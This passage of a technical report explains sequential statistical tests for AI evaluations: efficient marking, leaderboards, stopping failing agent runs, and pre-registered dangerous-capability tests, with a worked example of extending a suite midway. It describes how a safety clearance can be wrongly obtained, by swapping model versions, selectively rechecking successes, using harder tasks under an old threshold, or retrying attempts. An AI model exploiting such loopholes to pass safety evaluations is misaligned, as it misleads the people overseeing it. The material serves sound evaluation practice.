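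The experiments used models of about 70 billion parameters, such as Llama-3-70B, and one with eight 7-billion-parameter parts. Predictions came from models of 7 or 8 billion. The table gives the median number of marked answers needed for a 95% interval 5 percentage points wide:

| Dataset | Pool size | Standard e-value method | *CELEUS*, random questions and no predictions | Full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
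| SST-2 (film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method saves 54% to 62% of the marking, but the simpler version achieves most of that saving. In a separate simulation, the full method's interval missed the true value 2.1% of the time when marking stopped. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, regrouped the questions using answers it had already marked and missed 16.1% of the time, against a stated limit of 5%.

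These pools are far larger than most safety suites. *CELEUS* widens the interval for conclusions about questions outside the pool, by an amount that depends only on the pool's size. For 500 tasks, this adds 6.6 percentage points on each side, even if experts mark every answer. An interval with a total width of 5 points would need a pool of more than 3,500 tasks.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, predict each answer from earlier models' results on the same questions. In simulations with synthetic models, they compared several ways of choosing the next question. No method was always best, and picking questions at random was often competitive. One reason is that rarely chosen questions receive large corrections, which force the bettor to stake less. When testing an average score of 20%, making the least likely question a tenth as likely as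 under random choice cuts the largest permitted stake from 0.83 to 0.10. Poor predictions widen the interval without invalidating it, so evaluators can try a prediction method they don't fully trust. But random selection is simpler, and these results give little reason to replace it in a small suite.

### Ranking models and stopping failing runs

A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once and often updates them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nine of 20 single-run rankings of ten models differed from the ranking over 20 runs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, propose publishing only the differences that the evidence supports. For every ordered pair of models, the null hypothesis is that the first does not beat the second on the benchmark's average by more than a chosen margin. The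 method keeps the chance of ever publishing a false advantage for any pair at or below alpha, even if the organisers examine the results after each complete run and stop when they like.

The bettor must make each stake proportional to the question's weight in the average. Otherwise, if two models have the same average but one is better at algebra and the other at geometry, larger stakes on algebra would make the first look better overall. When answers depend on each other, as in a long conversation, the bettor groups them into a block and bets on the block's average.

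The cut-off also rises with the number of unresolved comparisons. At an alpha of 5%, a comparison normally needs wealth of 20, but every other comparison still below 20 adds its shortfall to that requirement. Ten models give 90 ordered pairs. If the 45 bets in the wrong direction have almost no wealth left, each of the other 45 needs about 920. Even so, the method settled 41 of the 45 pairs on GSM8K after two complete runs, 67% fewer than the best competing method needed.

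Sequential tests can also monitor an AI agent while it works on a single task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses scores that another model gives to each of the agent's actions. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. After each action, the method estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and it stops the run if this ratio gets too high. On one dataset, the method kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

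The true probabilities of the scores are unknown, so the method estimates them from earlier runs. Because these are estimates, it can't rely on Ville's inequality alone, and it sets the cut-off from the highest ratios reached in a separate set of successful runs. It needs at least 59 of these runs to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate stays below 5%. The guarantee applies only if new runs resemble the earlier ones, so a different agent, scoring model or mix of tasks would require new calibration data.

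### When the suite or the model changes

Each of these methods limits what evaluators can change. *CELEUS* and the method of Hsu and Shekhar estimate an average over a fixed set of questions. Adding questions changes that average, so a valid interval for the old set may not contain the new average. The leaderboard method has the same limit, and Gao and colleagues say that their comparisons don't extend to unseen questions. They also require separate runs to be independent, and runs aren't independent if a provider stores an answer and returns it again.

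New questions cause fewer problems for adaptive auditing, because its hypothesis is about a population of inputs rather than a list. The new questions must still be a random sample from the group the auditor is betting on. If another AI model writes them, they may overrepresent a weakness that is rare in practice, and the audit could report a weak spot in a group much smaller than 5% of real inputs.

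Changing the model is more dangerous, because the bets remain valid but no longer support the same conclusion. Suppose the first version in the hacking test fails 25 tasks, bringing wealth to 19.0, and the developer then replaces it with a version that succeeds half the time. One failure by the new version raises wealth to 21.4, which is enough for clearance, so it has an even chance of being cleared on its first task. Ville's inequality still holds, but the null hypothesis is now that both versions succeed at least 20% of the time. Rejecting it shows only that at least one version succeeds less than 20% of the time. Each new version therefore needs its own bettor, starting again from 1.

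Corrections to the scoring can also favour clearance. Changing one recorded success to a failure multiplies wealth by 1.125/0.5 = 2.25. If evaluators look for mistakes only in tasks recorded as successes, every correction raises wealth. They can avoid this bias by having someone who doesn't know the results check all the tasks, and then recalculating wealth with the original stakes.

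## A worked plan for an evaluation suite extended midway

Evaluators who change a group sequential test partway through can use the conditional error principle to work out how strict the rest of the test must be. The invented example below follows one developer through such a change.

### Registering the plan

Several groups have proposed that AI evaluators pre-register their tests. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol for doing so. Evaluators define their goals, choose their methods and analysis, and submit the plan to a time-stamped repository before they collect data. They later add a final report that explains every departure from the plan. They can keep the registration private or show it only to trusted reviewers, which suits tasks that would be dangerous to publish. They may also revise an earlier phase, so the protocol permits extending a suite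 midway if they document the change.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) also recommends pre-registration. The network brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The paper recommends that evaluators review and approve the experiments, and even a draft report of the results, before they start setting up the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

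Few evaluators seem to do any of this yet. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes a field for whether a test's designers registered their plans, including their criteria for selecting or excluding tasks. According to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a project page on the funding site Manifund, none of 635 benchmarks had that field filled in. The page promotes a tool for verifying such registrations, so its writer has a reason to emphasize the gap.

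Documenting a change lets readers see it, but they still can't tell how it affected the error rate. For that, the original plan must be specific enough to give a conditional error. The developer in this example registers the following:

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The model solves at least 20% of the dangerous tasks in a large pool |
| Model | One named version, with fixed prompts, tools and time limits |
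| Tasks | 400, drawn at random, with no two from the same family |
| Scoring | One fixed checking program; a refusal counts as a success |
| Alpha | 0.025, one-sided |
| Look | One, after 200 tasks |
| Spending function | O'Brien–Fleming-type |

The rule for scoring refusals can decide the result. Suppose a model solves 32 of 200 tasks and refuses another 20. Its success rate is 16% if refusals count as failures, 17.8% if the evaluators leave them out, and 26% if they count as successes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore includes the handling of refusals in its template, along with the exact version of any AI model used for scoring. Researchers also disclose how many prompts they tried before they settled on the registered one.

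Trying out prompts is legitimate, but the evaluators need separate tasks for it. The network's rule of thumb is to use 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final test. With 400 final tasks and 300 in reserve, the evaluators would need a pool of at least 2,333 tasks. The network adds that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share, so a developer with this many final tasks could manage with a smaller pool.

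### From 32 successes to a new limit

The test statistic measures how far the success rate falls below the threshold. For s successes in n tasks,

z = (0.20 − s/n)/√(0.20 × 0.80/n)

The evaluators then proceed as follows:

1. They turn the spending function into limits. It spends 0.0015 of alpha by the halfway point, which gives cut-offs of 2.96 at the look and 1.97 at the end. In whole tasks, they may clear the model if it has at most 23 successes in 200, or at most 64 in 400.
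2. They look at the results. The model has solved 32 of the first 200 tasks, or 16%. The standard error at the threshold is √(0.16/200), or 2.83 percentage points, so z = 4/2.83 = 1.41. This is below 2.96, and they don't clear the model.
3. They decide that they want 300 new tasks from the same pool instead of the remaining 200.
4. They calculate the conditional error of the original plan. The remaining 200 tasks would have needed a z of (1.969 − 0.707 × 1.414)/0.707 = 1.37, and a model at the threshold reaches that with probability 0.085.
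5. They find the limit for the new tasks, which they test on their own at the 0.085 level. A model at the threshold would solve 60 of the 300 on average, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 6.93. The limit is 60 − 1.37 × 6.93 = 50.5, so clearance requires at most 50 successes.
6. They register the new number of tasks and the new limit, and only then run the tasks.

These steps use the normal approximation, which the evaluators can check against exact binomial probabilities. Under the original plan, a model at the threshold would have had a 9.0% chance of solving 32 or fewer of the remaining 200 tasks. With 300 tasks, it has an 8.3% chance of solving 50 or fewer and a 10.8% chance of solving 51 or fewer. The limit is therefore 50 by either method, because a limit of 51 would exceed the original 9.0%.

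The extension is useful if the model really is below the threshold but not far below it:

| True success rate | Chance of clearance, remaining 200 tasks | Chance of clearance, 300 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 8% |
| 18% | 26% | 30% |
| 16% | 55% | 66% |
| 15% | 70% | 81% |
| 12% | 96% | 99% |

If the true rate equals the 16% seen so far, the evaluators would need about 460 new tasks for an 80% chance of clearance. They may choose that number instead if they do so before running any new tasks. They can't run both the 300 new tasks and the original 200 and report whichever set clears the model, because a model at the threshold would then have about a 17% chance of passing from this point.

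An ordinary test on all 500 tasks would allow 82 successes. The model has already solved 32 tasks, so this test also leaves 50 successes for the new tasks, but the two methods agree here only by coincidence. Suppose the model had solved 40 of the first 200 tasks and the evaluators had then added 1,000. The conditional error would be 0.3%, which allows 164 successes in the new tasks. The ordinary test would allow 172 in the new tasks, and a model at the threshold would have a 1.3% chance of passing, more than four times the 0.3% allowed by the original plan.

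### Harder tasks with the old threshold

Now suppose the evaluators think the old tasks are too easy for recent models, so they write the 300 new ones specially instead of drawing them from the same pool. A model at the danger threshold, which solves 20% of the old tasks, would solve only 10% of the new ones. If the evaluators keep the 20% null hypothesis, they still allow 50 successes. But a model at the threshold now averages 30 successes with a standard deviation of 5.2, so it passes 99.99% of the time.

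The damage doesn't depend on the interim result. If the evaluators always replaced the second half with 300 of these harder tasks, and recalculated the limit correctly from each interim result, they would clear about 89% of models at the threshold, compared with 2.5% under the registered plan.

The 0.085 is still correct, but the evaluators applied it to the wrong hypothesis. The conditional error principle allows a model at the danger threshold at most an 8.5% chance of passing the new stage. Such a model solves 10% of the new tasks, so the null hypothesis for that stage must be a success rate of at least 10%. The limit is then 30 − 1.37 × 5.20 = 22.9, which rounds down to 22 successes.

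The table compares the three versions. Its last row assumes that the new tasks reduce every model's odds of success by the same factor.

| | Same pool, 20% threshold | Harder tasks, 20% threshold | Harder tasks, 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes allowed in 300 | 50 | 50 | 22 |
| Chance of clearing a model at the danger threshold | 8.3% | 99.99% | 7.0% |
| Chance of clearing a model that solves 15% of the old tasks | 81% | over 99.99% | 57% |

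The planned error rates therefore still hold after a change of tasks only if the evaluators convert the threshold to an equivalent score on the new tasks. Easier tasks with an unchanged threshold would instead cause false alarms. The right-hand column also shows that harder tasks lower the chance of clearance. Models near the threshold solve few of them, so each task does less to separate a dangerous model from a safer one. The evaluators would need about 550 harder tasks to restore the 81% chance.

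Version numbers don't show this problem. The network recommends using a major number for significant design changes, a minor number for additions or adjustments, and a final number for bug fixes. Evaluators could reasonably label 300 extra tasks a minor change, whether or not the old threshold still applies. They could avoid confusion by publishing each version's threshold next to its number.

### Anchor tasks

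The evaluators probably won't have a model exactly at the danger threshold, so they have to estimate the 10%. They can do this with anchor tasks, which appear in both versions of the suite. Exam boards use shared questions in a similar way to compare papers from different years.

Suppose the new version includes 100 tasks from the old pool. Several other models, called reference models here, attempt the whole new version under the same conditions. The results below are invented:

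| Reference model | Anchor tasks solved | New tasks solved | Odds on anchors | Odds on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4.7% | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| B | 30% | 16.0% | 0.429 | 0.190 |
| C | 40% | 22.9% | 0.667 | 0.296 |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each model's odds on the new tasks are its odds on the old tasks divided by 2.25. The old threshold of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, so the new threshold has odds of 0.25/2.25 = 0.111, which is a success rate of 10%.

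Real results would not fit this neatly. With 100 anchors, a success rate of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the evaluators would need more anchors or many reference models. They should also allow for the remaining uncertainty in the threshold. One way is to set aside half a percentage point of the 8.5% conditional error and calculate a lower limit for the new threshold with 99.5% confidence. If that limit is 8%, they test the null hypothesis that the success rate is at least 8%, using a significance level of 8%, which allows 17 successes instead of 22. The chance of a false clearance from this point is then at most 8.5%, made up of 0.5% from a wrong threshold and 8% from the test.

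The tested model should attempt the anchors as well. If it does much better or worse on them than on the original tasks, the new software or prompts may have changed its performance. But the evaluators can't count an anchor as new evidence if the model already attempted it in the first 200 tasks.

Anchors work only if both versions measure the same ability. Suppose two reference models each solve 20% of the anchors, but one solves 5% of the new tasks and the other 18%. The new tasks then probably require a different skill, and no single threshold on them matches the old one. The evaluators would do better to finish the original 200 tasks as planned and treat the new ones as a separate test with its own danger threshold. Under the all-must-pass rule, the model would have to pass both tests, each at the full 2.5% level.

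Anchor tasks must also stay unchanged, because an updated task may be easier or harder than before. METR, for example, updated some of its tasks when it revised its suite in January 2026, so only the others make reliable anchors. If the new tasks leak, and the reference models have trained on them but the tested model hasn't, the tasks look easier than they are and the evaluators set the threshold too high.

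### Correcting scores and dropping tests

A scoring error can reverse a conclusion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a pre-registered study of how test conditions affect safety scores, describes a fault in a text-matching rule that created a false gap of 48 percentage points. A missing formatting step made another score appear to be 0%. The researchers found both problems by comparing the models' raw answers with the scores.

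Evaluators who find such an error should correct every affected result, including those from before the look. If they recheck only the 32 successes in the example and find nine that should have been failures, the count falls to 23, just low enough to clear the model at the look. If they also recheck the 168 failures and find eight that should have been successes, the count is 31 and they do not clear the model. The network recommends keeping full logs, which makes a complete recheck possible without running the model again.

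Dropping faulty tasks is safe if the reason is unrelated to the tested model's performance. For example, the evaluators might remove 50 of the remaining 200 tasks because the checking program rejects their known correct solutions. The test then ends with 350 tasks, like a trial that collects less data than expected. The final cut-off is still about 1.97, but the maximum number of successes allowed falls from 64 to 55.

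If the evaluators drop a whole test, the developer can replace it with another test of the same danger or state that the clearance doesn't cover that danger. Under the all-must-pass rule, the replacement starts with no data and uses the full 2.5% level, while the other tests continue as planned.

### Better elicitation and new models

Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. If evaluators improve elicitation midway, the earlier results understate what the model can do. A model that solves 20% of tasks with the best prompts but 16% with weaker ones would pass the original 400-task plan about 53% of the time. The results with weaker prompts are therefore no evidence that the model is safe with better ones, and the evaluators need to start again with new tasks.

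A fresh start gives the same model another chance to pass. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, handles repeated attempts with an error budget set in advance. Every audit that starts uses up part of the budget, even if the auditors never finish the audit. If the developer in the example divided alpha equally among five attempts, with no interim looks, each would allow at most 59 successes in 400 tasks instead of 64. A model with a true success rate of 14% would then pass a given attempt 70% of the time, compared with 89% under the original plan.

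A new model version needs its own test too, but the evaluators can write the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its protocol on 14 existing models and registered the final version on 25 March 2026. The registered plan fixed the datasets, 11 test configurations, the rules for reading and excluding answers, and the thresholds. The first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, provided the confirmatory test, and five later models served as exploratory follow-ups. Nobody had Grok 4.20's results when the plan was registered, so they could not have influenced it.

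A plan can allow for small technical changes without requiring a restart. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the registered plan for one study allowed a single change of graphics card and driver before the first replication run. The researchers made that change, and any later change would have stopped the study.

Evaluators who can't keep to their plan can still report the results but make a weaker claim. *Safety Under Scaffolding* was supposed to use new questions in its second phase, but the 600 questions it used were also part of the main dataset. The paper discloses this overlap and calls the results purely descriptive. A developer in the same position could publish its scores without using them to clear a model.

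For the developer in the example, the possible changes and their consequences are:

| Change | Method | What to agree beforehand | Does testing start afresh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks from the same pool | Conditional error of the original plan, applied to the new tasks alone | Before the first task: null hypothesis, alpha, look, spending function and planned total. Before the new tasks: their number and the new limit | No |
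| Harder tasks | Conditional error, with the threshold carried over | Anchor tasks, reference models, the formula for the new threshold and the allowance for uncertainty | No, if the threshold can be carried over. Otherwise the new tasks form a separate test |
| Corrected scoring | Rescore all affected results and apply the original limits | What counts as an error, and that checkers who don't know the scores will review successes and failures alike | No, if the logs are complete. Rerun any tasks whose answers are missing or damaged |
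| A dropped test | All-must-pass rule, with a replacement or a narrower claim | Grounds for dropping a test that don't depend on the tested model's results | Only the replacement |
| Better elicitation | A new test of the same model on new tasks | The maximum number of attempts, the alpha for each, and separate tasks for tuning | Yes |
| A new model version | A new test, with limits on feedback if the tasks are reused | Which version counts, whether alpha covers one version or a whole series, and who may see the results | Yes |
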